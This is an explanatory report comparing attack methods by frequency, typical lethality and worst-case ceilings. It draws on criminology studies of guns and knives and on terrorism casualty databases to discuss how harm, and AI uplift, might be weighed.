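# Typical Death Tolls and Worst-Case Death Tolls: How to Judge the Harm of an Attack Method, and of AI Assistance

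## What does it mean to rank attack methods by harm?

An attack method is the means by which an attacker hurts people: a knife, a firearm, an explosive, a disease agent. Criminologists and terrorism researchers compare methods and crimes by the harm they do, partly to help police forces and governments decide where to spend money. AI developers now face a similar problem when they decide which kinds of help a chatbot should refuse. One answer is that the most harmful kind is help with the methods that could kill the most people. Whether that is right depends on what "most harmful" means, and the phrase can refer to several quantities that often give different rankings.

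### Two invented methods

Suppose attackers use one method, the common method, 1,000 times a year. It kills one person per attack on average, and no single attack could kill more than 30. Attackers use another, the rare method, once every ten years. An attack with it usually kills nobody, and none has killed anyone so far, but the most capable attackers could use it to kill 100,000 people.

| Quantity | Common method | Rare method | Which looks worse |
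|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 attacks a year | 0.1 attacks a year | Common |
| Lethality per attack, on record | 1 death | 0 deaths | Common |
| Total deaths in the past decade | 10,000 | 0 | Common |
| Observed maximum | 30 deaths | 0 deaths | Common |
| Method ceiling | 30 deaths | 100,000 deaths | Rare |

Frequency is the number of attacks with a method in a given period, and lethality per attack is the average number of deaths in each one. Multiplying the two gives total deaths. The observed maximum is the highest toll recorded so far. The method ceiling is the highest toll the most capable attackers could cause with the method, whether or not that has ever happened. Anyone with a good record of past attacks can work out the first four measures. The ceiling has to be estimated, and nobody can check the estimate against events unless an attack comes close to the worst case.

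Averages and maxima come apart in real data too. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing*, terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, a little under two deaths per attack. A summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, puts the deadliest single attack at 120 deaths in 2025, 237 in 2024 and more than 1,100 in 2023. An average of about two gives no hint that one attack can kill over 1,100. (The worst attack of the year can shrink from one year to the next, as it did here. The observed maximum covers the whole record, so it can only stay put or rise.)

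Medical researchers often use another measure, the case-fatality rate, which is the share of wounded victims who die. *Situational and Victim Correlates of Increased Case Fatality Rates*, a study of Los Angeles shootings, applies it to gun assaults. For US hospitals in 2016–2018, *Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism* reports a rate of 1.05% for assaults with sharp objects and 15.3% for firearms. The case-fatality rate is easy to confuse with lethality per attack. A bomb that wounds 200 people and kills 10 of them has a case-fatality rate of 5%, about a third of the firearm figure, but it kills ten times as many people as a shooting that kills one.

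### How criminologists came to weigh harm

Police statistics have mostly been counts of crimes, which can be badly misleading. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)* points out that 500 extra thefts raise the total by the same amount as 500 extra homicides. Researchers had been trying to fix this since at least the 1960s, often by asking panels or the public to rate the seriousness of different offences, but police forces never adopted those scales for daily use.

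*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) proposes a simple measure of harm. It multiplies the number of crimes of each type by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender, then adds up the results. A homicide counts as 5,475 days (15 years), a robbery as 365 and a shop theft as 2, so 500 homicides come to about 2.7 million days and 500 shop thefts to 1,000.

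The weights change the trend as well as the total. In the British figures that Sherman and his co-authors used, the number of crimes fell by 37% between 2002/03 and 2011/12, while weighted harm fell by only about a fifth. Part of the reason is that thefts from vehicles, which carry little weight, fell by some 363,000. They made up nearly a fifth of the drop in the count and about 2% of the drop in harm.

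They also considered using the maximum sentence as the weight, but decided against it because the maximum is "driven by rare cases, not typical ones". Stealing a milk bottle would have counted as much as the most serious theft the law covers. Their choice was sensible for their purpose because they were adding up crimes that had already happened, so they didn't need to ask how bad each one might have been. That reasoning applies much less to attacks that haven't happened yet.

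Other research measures how often violence kills. *Less Frequent, More Deadly* (2025), a brief on 17 large cities by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, defines lethality as the number of homicides per 1,000 aggravated assaults and robberies. The average rose from 18.5 in 2018 to 22.2 in 2024. This ratio can rise without any more deaths, for instance if robberies fall and homicides stay level.

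Something similar happened nationally. Berg and Rogers (2025), in *Trends in the Lethality of Crime*, found that between 1994 and 2020 the US assault rate fell by 80% and the homicide rate by 29%, so homicides per 1,000 assaults rose from 2.0 to 7.2. The data support ranking 1994 as worse by total killings and 2020 as worse by the deadliness of an assault. More recently, Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, report that lethality in a 17-city sample was 23% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although aggravated assaults in their wider sample fell by only 2%. Berg and Rogers's ratio isn't comparable with the one for the 17 cities, because they took assaults from a household survey that includes verbal threats.

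### Putting a number on what hasn't happened

Crime harm indices and lethality ratios are both calculated from recorded events, so the rare method would score zero on either. Expected harm is the usual way to include events that haven't occurred. It is calculated by multiplying the toll of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

For simplicity, assume that an attack with the rare method kills 100,000 people with probability *p* and otherwise kills nobody. With one attack every ten years, expected deaths per year are 0.1 × *p* × 100,000, or 10,000*p*. The common method kills 1,000 people a year, so the two methods have the same expected annual deaths if *p* is 1 in 10. If *p* is 1 in 100, the rare method's expected harm is 100 deaths a year, a tenth of the common method's, even though its mean toll per attack is 1,000 deaths, compared with 1 for the common method.

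The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and the historical record does little to establish it. A century would contain about ten attacks with the rare method. If *p* were 1 in 10, there would be a 35% chance that all ten killed nobody. If *p* were 1 in 100, that chance would be 90%. So if a century passed without a death from the rare method, we couldn't reliably tell whether it was as harmful as the common one or only a tenth as harmful.

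*Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a 2005 RAND monograph by Willis, Morral and colleagues, calculates risk by multiplying three components: threat (the annual probability of a particular attack on a particular target), vulnerability (the probability that such an attack does damage) and consequences (how much damage a successful attack does). For the rare method these are 0.1, *p* and 100,000. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 works and found that the field mostly defines terrorism risk by the same three components. Willis and his colleagues caution that analysts tend to plug in a best estimate for each component even when it is probably wrong, which makes the result look far more precise than it is.

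Kaplan and Garrick (1981) raised an older and more basic objection to using one number. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they complained that multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed instead listing each thing that could happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst outcome down produces a curve that gives, for any toll, the chance of at least that many deaths. The typical attack falls somewhere along the curve, and the ceiling is where the curve ends. Kaplan and Garrick hold that the whole curve is the risk and its average is only a summary. At *p* = 1 in 10, the two invented methods have the same average but very different curves. Kaplan and Garrick's definition doesn't determine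 which curve is worse.

### Whose ceiling?

So far "the ceiling" has meant the highest toll a method could cause in anyone's hands. An actor ceiling is the highest toll a particular attacker could cause with the skills, money and help available to them. For the rare method, nearly everyone's actor ceiling is zero because they couldn't carry out the attack at all, but a few experts have a ceiling of 100,000 deaths. Help that lets a novice do what those experts can already do raises the novice's ceiling to 100,000 without changing the method's ceiling. A discovery that lets the experts kill a million people raises the method's ceiling but may not change the novice's.

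Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, made roughly this distinction when he wrote about the "ceiling of harm". He expected large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mainly to give more people access to existing capabilities. He expected biological design tools, AI systems that help design proteins and other biological agents, to raise the ceiling itself. Some cases are hard to classify. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that one person can use one car as a weapon today and might be able to use a fleet of them in future. That would clearly raise the person's ceiling, but whether it would raise the method's ceiling depends partly on how we count, since a large enough group of drivers could already do the same.

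The standard term for what AI adds is uplift: the extra ability a person gains from AI, compared with the other tools and information they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio,

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI,

where the people without AI still have web search and other ordinary resources. A U of 1 means that the AI adds nothing, and a U of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If someone couldn't do the task at all before, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning flag that calls for the closest scrutiny.

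U doesn't include death tolls, so it is a poor guide to ceilings when taken alone. U can be infinite for a novice while the method's ceiling stays the same, and a U of 1.2 for the few people at the frontier of a field might raise it. Evidence on uplift also tends to cover only part of what an attack would take. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models often performed at expert level or better, but on tasks done at a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies practical laboratory skill as the missing link. Experts in the relevant field probably gain different benefits, mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

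### The argument from the ceiling

The case for judging help by its ceiling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The method limits the toll, apart from what the attacker intends.
2. A few very large attacks can dominate total harm.
3. Some attackers would use a higher limit if they had one.
4. So we should judge help to attackers by the limit it raises.

Criminologists call the effect in premise 1 instrumentality, meaning the weapon's own contribution to the outcome. *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (Braga and Cook, 2018) describes an opposing camp that thinks the assailant's intent decides who dies. Premise 2 is plausible where tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Premise 3 must account for substitution, an attacker's switch to another method when the first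 is unavailable. Someone who can't get help with the rare method may use the common one instead, so the harm done by the help is only the difference between the two attacks' tolls.

The word "limit" also changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Premise 1 is about methods, whereas much of the worry about AI is about actors. Suppose help from an AI makes many more people capable of using the rare method, so that attacks come once a year instead of once a decade, while *p* stays at 1 in 100. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 1,000, the same as for the common method, but the method ceiling doesn't change. If "limit" in the conclusion meant only the method ceiling, this help would count as harmless, which can't be what anyone intends. The conclusion has to cover actor ceilings too, and even then it leaves out how many actors get the help. AI companies' safety thresholds for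 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are ambiguous in the same way.

People who accept the conclusion may also interpret it in quite different ways. On a weak reading, a ranking must count a method's worst-case death toll as well as its frequency and typical lethality. This rules out ranking the rare method as harmless because its record shows no deaths. Anyone who accepts Kaplan and Garrick's curve must also accept this reading.

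On a strong reading, the ceiling matters more than typical tolls, so helping with the rare method is worse than helping with the common one, even though the common one kills 1,000 people every year. Premises worded with "can" and "some" are too weak to support this reading. Judged by expected harm, it ranks the two invented methods correctly only when *p* is above 1 in 10. One could defend it at a lower *p* by giving catastrophes extra weight, because a society might absorb 1,000 deaths a year for a century and still be broken by 100,000 in a week. That may well be right, but it is a value judgement that needs its own defence. Willis and his colleagues at RAND list disagreement over how to value consequences as a source of uncertainty separate from error in the estimates, so a better estimate of *p* wouldn't remove it.

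## Does the weapon change whether a victim dies?

The argument from the ceiling starts from the claim that the method limits how many people an attack can kill, whatever the attacker intends. Since the 1950s, criminologists have debated a narrower claim, that the weapon affects whether the victim of an assault dies. Nearly all their evidence comes from shootings and stabbings in American cities, and it counts each victim separately.

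Marvin Wolfgang, who studied killings in Philadelphia, thought the weapon mattered little. In *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958), he argued that taking away the gun would prevent few shooting deaths, because the offender "would select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal". He made an exception for killings by or of police officers. On this view, whether a victim dies depends mostly on how badly the attacker wanted the victim dead. Criminal law tends toward the same view when it reserves its harshest sentences for attackers whose victims die.

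*Firearms Homicides and Gun Control Effectiveness* (1972) explains that the substitution hypothesis, under which a ban on guns would achieve nothing, requires both that killers are determined and that most of the weapons they might use instead are as lethal as guns.

Few later sceptics went as far as Wolfgang. According to Wells's report to the US National Institute of Justice, *The Situational Role of Firearms in Violent Encounters*, the criminologist Gary Kleck accepts that intent and weapon both matter. But he objects that people who most want to kill tend to pick the deadlier weapon, so some of a gun's apparent deadliness comes from the user's intent. He expects the weapon's effect to shrink, but not disappear, once researchers account for intent.

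### Knives and guns in Chicago

Zimring tested Wolfgang's claim in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), using Chicago police records from the previous three years. He reasoned that removing guns would save lives only if a good share of killings came from attackers who weren't set on killing, and if the weapon those attackers would probably use instead was less deadly.

Nobody records an attacker's intentions, so Zimring looked at circumstances. In 1967, 82% of Chicago homicides grew out of altercations, such as domestic quarrels and arguments over money or drink. In 54%, the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Of the people shot dead, 70% had a single wound. Most guns hold several rounds, so this suggests that many shooters stopped when they could have kept firing. Zimring called the intent behind such attacks ambiguous, meaning that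 the attacker wants to do harm and has some sense that the victim might die, but isn't determined to make sure the victim dies.

He took knives as the likely substitute because they were the next most common murder weapon. These are his totals for 1965–67, with the death rate worked out from them:

| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
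| Firearms | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

Knife attacks were more than twice as common as gun attacks but killed half as many people. A gun attack was about five times as likely as a knife attack to end in death.

Weaker intent among knife attackers doesn't seem to explain the gap in death rates. Zimring calculated that it could do so only if more than 75% of the reported knife attacks lacked serious intent, even assuming that every gun attack had it. He checked this against four weeks of records from late 1967, covering 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks, using the location of the worst wound as a guide to the attacker's intent. About 70% of the knife attacks had caused a wound in a dangerous part of the body, compared with 56% of the gun attacks, so the knife attacks looked, if anything, more serious.

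He then repeated the comparison using assumptions that worked against his conclusion, counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that had left a deep wound in a dangerous place. Gun attacks still killed two and a half times as often, though that month had only eight knife deaths, so this figure is less reliable than the three-year totals. Under-reporting probably doesn't explain the gap either. Victims are less likely to report attacks that seem minor, and if that removes more knife attacks than gun attacks from the files, the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

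Zimring wrote that replacing guns with knives would have a "quite substantial" effect, but he couldn't estimate it more precisely from his data. He rejected the inference from the five-to-one ratio that the switch would prevent four-fifths of gun killings, because some killers surely were single-minded about killing and he couldn't tell how many.

In 1983, James Wright, Peter Rossi and Kathleen Daly criticized Zimring for inferring attackers' intent from the circumstances of their attacks, and much of their criticism is fair. As Wells recounts it, they pointed out that a person can form a firm intention to kill seconds before the attack, during a trivial quarrel. Drink might strengthen a wish to kill as easily as weaken it, and the victim's race and sex, which Zimring had also compared, are no evidence of what the attacker wanted. Wells adds that police files leave out many minor assaults,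 so the wounds they record will tend to be serious whichever weapon caused them. These criticisms show that Zimring hadn't ruled out the possibility that most killers are determined to kill, but they don't show that most are.

### Calibre as a natural experiment

People who attack with knives may differ in many ways from people who attack with guns. People who shoot with small handguns are less likely to differ as much from people who shoot with large ones, so Zimring (1972), in *The Medium Is the Message*, compared shootings by calibre, roughly the width of the bullet. Fatal and non-fatal shootings looked much alike in their circumstances and in the people involved, but victims were more likely to die when the calibre was larger. Zimring named this effect "instrumentality".

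Anthony Braga and Philip Cook repeated that analysis with better data in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*. Between 2010 and 2014, the Boston police recorded 221 gun homicides and 1,012 criminal shootings that the victim survived. Braga and Cook included all the homicides but had the resources to code only 300 of the survivors, 60 drawn at random from each year. They excluded a few cases, such as shotgun shootings, which left 220 deaths and 291 survivors. The police had identified the calibre for 183 of the deaths and 184 of the survivors, so they could compare calibres in 367 cases.

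The researchers first checked whether calibre was related to other factors that might explain a death. They found no statistically significant relationship with the victim's sex, race, age or criminal record, the motive, whether the shooting happened indoors, the number of shots, or the number or location of wounds. They then estimated how the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) changed with calibre, adjusting for the victim's characteristics, the neighbourhood and whether the shooting was indoors. Compared with small calibres, the odds were 2.3 times as high for medium calibres and 4.5 times as high for large ones. The estimate for large calibres is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 8.7.

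| Calibre | Died | Survived | Rough share of all victims who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 | 38 | 12% |
| Medium | 100 | 113 | 16% |
| Large | 60 | 33 | 28% |

The percentages in the last column are this report's own estimates. The study's sample contains nearly every death but under a third of the survivors, so its raw counts make shootings look deadlier than they were. The estimates correct for this by scaling both groups up to the city's totals, assuming that the cases with unknown calibre resemble the rest. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *High caliber firearms more likely to kill* says that victims of large-calibre guns were nearly five times as likely to die, a common misreading that confuses odds with probability. On the scaled counts, they were about two and a half times as likely to die.

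The raw counts also give odds ratios of about 1.5 for medium calibres and 3.0 for large, smaller than the published ones. It isn't obvious why adjustment should change them so much, since calibre seemed unrelated to the factors Braga and Cook adjusted for. Without the adjustment, chance could explain the gap between small and medium calibres, but not easily the gap between small and large.

Finally, Braga and Cook simulated what would have happened if all these shootings had involved small-calibre guns and nothing else had changed. The average predicted probability of death in their sample fell from 0.499 to 0.302, a 39.5% reduction in gun homicides. Applying the small-calibre death rate from the table to all of Boston's shooting victims gives a reduction of about 35%, so the 39.5% estimate doesn't depend heavily on the regression.

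Braga and Cook call this "akin to an experiment". In a real experiment, researchers would assign the guns at random, so determined shooters would be spread evenly across the calibres and couldn't explain any difference in deaths. Nobody assigned guns in Boston, but if shooters used whatever gun they could get, the result would look much the same. Calibre would then be unrelated to everything about the shooting except whether the victim died, which is the pattern Braga and Cook found.

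These checks didn't find a relationship, but with a few hundred cases, some were too imprecise to rule one out. Compared with victims hit only in the limbs, those with wounds in the most dangerous places had about 2.2 times the odds of having been shot with a large-calibre gun rather than a small-calibre one. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 6.7, so the data are consistent with no link and also with quite a strong one. The estimated link with the number of shots fired was much closer to zero.

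In *New York Times Resurrects Flawed Study* (2019), NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, complained that the model of who died left out the number and location of wounds. Omitting a variable distorts the result only if the variable is related to calibre as well as to death. Braga and Cook had tested for that, but their test was imprecise for wound location, so the complaint has some force. NRA-ILA nevertheless doesn't dispute the basic finding, which it calls "obvious to any middle school physics student". It even argues that restrictions on cheap small handguns probably pushed criminals towards larger calibres, which would be a reason to regret those restrictions only if larger calibres kill more people.

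Unmeasured intent could still explain part of the result. A shooter bent on killing might choose a more powerful gun and also be more persistent or skilful in ways that police files don't capture, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute deaths to the gun. Intent seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have to be closely tied to calibre yet barely show up in the motive, the number of shots or the wounds. The exact 39.5% deserves less confidence than the direction of the effect, especially because it comes from one city and a comparison group of 61 small-calibre victims.

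### Asking the attackers

Braga and Cook's cases all begin with somebody who has already been shot. A weapon may also affect whether an attack happens at all and whether it injures anyone. For a given confrontation,

P(death) = P(attack) × P(injury, given an attack) × P(death, given an injury).

A weapon can raise some of these three terms and lower others. In 1991 Kleck and Karen McElrath estimated each of them for violence between strangers, using US victim surveys and homicide records. According to Wells's summary, an offender with a gun was less likely to attack, and an attack with a gun was less likely to injure, but a gunshot wound was more likely to kill. The first term might fall in robberies, for example, because a robber with a gun can usually get the money with a threat, whereas an unarmed one often starts with force. Overall, a gun still made death more likely in Kleck and McElrath's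 data. Their work is a reason to think that death rates among the wounded overstate the harm guns do across all confrontations, but it doesn't support Wolfgang's view that the weapon is nearly irrelevant.

Researchers can't tell from victim surveys what the offender wanted, so they have had to guess from other facts, and two studies made opposite but reasonable assumptions. Kleck and McElrath assumed that robbers are more willing to hurt people than ordinary assailants are, because robbers tend to have worse criminal records. In a similar 1996 study, Richard Felson and Steven Messner assumed that robbers are less willing, because a robber wants property while an assailant wants to do harm.

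To address this problem, Wells interviewed male prisoners about violent incidents and incidents that had nearly turned violent, and asked whether they had meant to injure the other person. He found that having a gun made an attack more likely, which contradicts Kleck and McElrath. It also made injury less likely once an attack had begun, but made the injuries that did occur more severe. These effects did not differ between men who had intended to injure and men who hadn't.

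Wells and Julie Horney's *Weapons Effects and Individual Intent To Do Harm* (2002), based on interviews with just over 700 offenders, also found that a gun or a knife made an attack more likely. The method has obvious problems, since prisoners are an unusual group, memories of a fight fade, and people may make their motives sound better afterwards. Wells and Horney also repeat Kleck's caution that those who want to do the most harm may be the ones who choose guns. But asking people what they intended is still better evidence than inferring it from the type of crime, and the gun mattered even after accounting for the intent offenders reported.

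Together with the Chicago and Boston figures, this makes Wolfgang's original position hard to defend. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

### Would they have killed anyway?

The practical question is what share of people prevented from killing with a gun would kill by other means. RAND asked gun-policy experts this in 2016, and *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) reports their answers. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive gun laws, with the middle half of answers between 60% and 100%. Among experts who favoured restrictive laws, the median was 20%, with the middle half between 10% and 30%.

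Zimring's ratio gives a rough way to check these answers. Suppose every gun attacker used a knife instead, with the same intent, and knife attacks were a fifth as deadly. Then 20 of every 100 people who would have died from gunshots would still die, which is the restrictive group's median. Under the assumptions Zimring deliberately biased against his own conclusion, 40 would die. For 90 to die, the substitute attacks would have to be nearly as deadly as shootings, and nothing in the Chicago data suggests that they were. Attackers might instead switch to a different gun or drop the attack. In The Regulatory Review's *Guns Do Kill People*, Braga and Cook argue that regulation would save lives even if it only moved shooters to less powerful guns.

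The experts' gap narrowed when RAND changed the question. In 2020 it asked how preventing 100 gun homicides would change the number of other homicides in the whole population. Answers could be a fall as well as a rise, since preventing a shooting may also prevent a revenge killing. The permissive group's median was 25 extra deaths and the restrictive group's was 2. Smart and colleagues warn that the wording and the people surveyed both changed, so the narrower gap doesn't show that experts changed their minds. The permissive group was also small, with 16 members in 2016. All these estimates are opinions, so they show how widely people who work on gun policy disagree but are not evidence about what attackers do.

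Both groups in the survey mainly wanted fewer homicides and suicides, but they disagreed about which laws would achieve that. Morral, Schell and Tankard (2018), who reported the survey's first round, named substitution as one of the factual questions most in need of research.

Substitution also depends on which weapons attackers can get, so the American findings may not apply elsewhere. *In the line of fire* (Krüsselmann, 2024) tested three theories of weapon choice, developed mostly in the United States, on 2,275 Dutch homicides from 2000 to 2020. The theories predict that killers turn to guns when the victim is physically strong, threatening or a stranger. The Dutch results didn't fit these predictions once the analysis accounted for the situation, such as where the killing happened. Krüsselmann concludes that the theories assume attackers can choose their weapon freely, which few Dutch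 attackers can do. The Netherlands has about three guns per 100 people, compared with 120 in the United States. Where guns are scarce, the weapon someone uses may depend more on their contacts than on how much they want to kill.

### One victim at a time

Every death rate in this dispute describes the chance that an attack kills a particular victim. The toll of an attack with several victims also depends on how many people the attacker manages to wound:

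deaths = number wounded × case-fatality rate.

Zimring and his successors measured instrumentality by the case-fatality rate, the share of wounded victims who die, which can't exceed 100%. If about 12% of the people shot with small-calibre guns in Boston died, a more powerful weapon could have multiplied deaths among the same victims by at most about eight. The number of people wounded has no such limit. The death toll of a mass stabbing or shooting depends heavily on that number, which bans on large magazines try to reduce, but neither the Chicago nor the Boston study measured it.

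Zimring wrote in 1968 that a weapon could be more dangerous either because attacks with it are more likely to kill or because it makes possible attacks that another weapon doesn't. He gave a gun's range as the obvious example of the second. Krüsselmann adds that a gun can wound several people in a short time. Zimring had no figures on attacks that would never have happened without a gun, and he thought range mattered in comparatively few homicides, since most victims knew their killers and died indoors. He therefore measured only how often attacks killed. That was reasonable for barroom fights and domestic quarrels, but it leaves the premise about limits on the death toll largely untested.

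## How deadly are the worst attacks with each method?

Terrorism databases record how many people each attack killed and injured, so they are a better source on attacks with many victims than police files from Chicago or Boston. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, compared weapons using the database of the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). The database drew heavily on RAND's records of attacks since 1968, and by June 2006 it covered 28,445 attacks in 187 countries. Clauset and colleagues used only the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured someone, because they thought these were the least prone to reporting bias.

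The tolls below include both the dead and the injured. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of each weapon's casualties that came from its worst attack.

| Weapon | Attacks | Mean toll | Largest toll | Share from the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 107 | 17% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 1,058 | 6% |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 5,213 | 6% |
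| Fire | 133 | 16.8 | 1,200 | 54% |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 | 96% |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 9.3 | 5,010 | 54% |

Knives have the lowest mean toll and the lowest maximum. Attackers used firearms and explosives about equally often, but an attack with explosives hurt between four and five times as many people on average. For fire and for chemical or biological weapons, the mean is a poor guide to a typical attack because a single event accounts for most of the casualties in each category. Excluding the worst attack lowers the mean for fire from 16.8 to about 8 but barely changes the mean for explosives.

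The categories are also very broad. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* (Regens, Schultheiss and Mould, 2015) split explosives into three groups and found 25 injuries per suicide bombing, 19 per vehicle bombing and fewer than 4 per attack with grenades and other explosives. Clauset and colleagues put the attacks of 11 September 2001 under "other" instead of a named weapon because they considered the weapon unconventional. The attacks count as three entries because each entry in the MIPT database covers one target in one city on one day.

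### One bad number from Tokyo

The chemical and biological row depends on the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The database records 12 dead and 5,000 injured. Clauset and colleagues, citing two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn that this toll is "erroneously high." They also misdate the attack to 1998.

Bogen and Jones (2005), in *Risks of Mortality and Morbidity from Worldwide Terrorism*, traced the figure to an entry logged two weeks after the attack. More than 5,500 people had gone to Tokyo clinics, but well over 70% had no physical symptoms, and nearly all the others had mild ones that passed within a day. Bogen and Jones counted 234 people as injured, 54 of them critically or severely and an estimated 180 moderately.

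Replacing Tokyo's 5,012 with 234 in the table lowers the mean for chemical and biological weapons from 274 to about 23, not far above the mean for explosives. The largest toll for these weapons is then 234, well below the largest for firearms or fire. Leaving Tokyo out gives a mean of about 11.

The correction is probably right for Tokyo, but it makes the comparison with bombs less fair. The largest toll for explosives comes from the 1998 bombing in Nairobi, and it appears to be based on an equally round figure of 5,000 injured, which Bogen and Jones did not correct. They suspect that much of the database is based on early news reports. For Israel between late 2000 and mid-2003, the database lists 2,861 injuries from terrorism, while the national hospital registry lists 1,661. Part of the gap exists because the registry leaves out people whose injuries didn't require hospital admission. If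 Bogen and Jones had applied the same correction to every bombing, the tolls for explosives would presumably have fallen too.

Newer sources also give different counts. According to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, the city's police counted 13 dead and 6,226 people who reported an injury. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives 5,500 injured, and *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives 7 dead and 500 injured. The counts of the injured differ by a factor of more than 26, and the counts of the dead by a factor of less than two.

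Averages for chemical attacks have the same problem. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) analyzed 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. It reports a mean of 49.6 injuries per chemical attack, about fifteen times the mean of 3.2 for all terrorism. The 353 attacks in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* injured 996 people and killed 44. That is 2.8 injuries per attack, slightly below the mean for all terrorism, and about one death for every eight attacks, compared with more than two deaths per attack for all terrorism.

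### Counting only the dead

The three largest tolls in the table are almost the same: 5,213 for Nairobi, 5,012 for Tokyo, and 5,010 under "other", which is almost certainly the 11 September attack on New York. But 2,749 people died in New York, about 213 in Nairobi and 12 in Tokyo, so ranking the attacks by deaths changes their order and shows large differences between them.

The ranking of guns and bombs also depends on the measure. In Bogen and Jones's data, bombs caused about five times as many casualties as guns but only twice as many deaths. UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks* describes a study by Robert Tessler and colleagues of 2,817 attacks between 2002 and 2016 in richer countries (the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand). Attackers used explosives in 49% of these attacks and firearms in 9.2%, yet firearms accounted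 for 566 of the 1,031 deaths. Newshub's *Terror attacks using guns kill more people, study finds* (2017) reports averages of 2.2 deaths per firearm attack and 0.4 per explosives attack.

By subtraction, the attacks without a firearm killed just under 0.2 people each, so gun attacks were about twelve times as deadly. Scientific American's *Gun Terrorism Is the Deadliest Kind* says they were only four times as deadly, which is hard to reconcile with the published totals, but gun attacks were much deadlier by either figure.

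These averages differ from the MIPT table partly because Tessler and colleagues included attacks that hurt nobody. Such attacks are common with explosives, in part because some bombers aim only at property. *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal*, from START, the research centre that runs the Global Terrorism Database, reports that 40% of US terrorist attacks with firearms between 1970 and 2014 killed someone, compared with 4% of attacks without them. In other countries the figures were 70% and 28%.

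The choice of years also affects the result. Tessler's period begins less than four months after 11 September 2001, when attackers in New York killed more than two and a half times as many people as all 2,817 attacks in the study combined. If the period had started a year earlier, firearms would not have accounted for most of the deaths. The finding that guns kill more people per attack than bombs is a good guide to ordinary terrorism in rich countries, but not to which method can kill the most people in a single attack.

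In *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks*, Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2021) identified 149 attacks since 1970 that each killed more than 100 people, or 0.09% of the total. About half of all attacks killed nobody. The 149 included 46 bombings, 43 armed assaults, 23 hostage incidents and 27 attacks that combined more than one method. "Armed assault" covers blades as well as guns, so these figures don't show how many of the worst attacks involved a firearm. They do show that explosives aren't the only method that has caused very high death tolls.

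### Public shootings and stabbings

Mass killings in public places by people outside organised groups are a better guide to what one person can do with a weapon than attacks by terrorist groups, which can send many attackers at once. In *Public Mass Shootings Around the World*, Silva leaves out organised terrorism, state-sponsored violence and fighting over territory. Silva finds that 52 public mass shootings and five public mass stabbings worldwide each killed ten or more people between 2000 and 2022.

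That ten-to-one gap reflects both how common each kind of attack is and how deadly it is. If mass shootings are more common than mass stabbings, more of them will pass any threshold, even if the two are equally deadly. The five stabbings also show that an attacker with a knife can kill ten people, although few do.

Comparing two school attacks from the same day in 2012 shows the weapon's effect apart from how often each weapon is used. By Silva's count, the gunman at Sandy Hook Elementary School in the United States shot 27 people, 26 of whom died. At Chenpeng Village Primary School in China, an attacker with a knife wounded 24 people, all of whom survived. The number of people hit was nearly equal, so almost all of the difference in deaths came from the case-fatality rate. This fits what Zimring found in Chicago, but Silva chose the pair as an illustration, and it exaggerates the usual gap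 between guns and knives.

Even among mass shootings, Sandy Hook was unusual. The Rockefeller Institute's *Global Mass Shooting Factsheet*, which Silva maintains, covers 220 mass shootings that killed 1,747 people and wounded 1,760, so about half of those shot died. That share is inflated because the factsheet only includes shootings with at least four deaths. A shooting in which twenty people were hit and three died wouldn't be in the data. The shootings killed about eight people on average, both inside and outside the United States.

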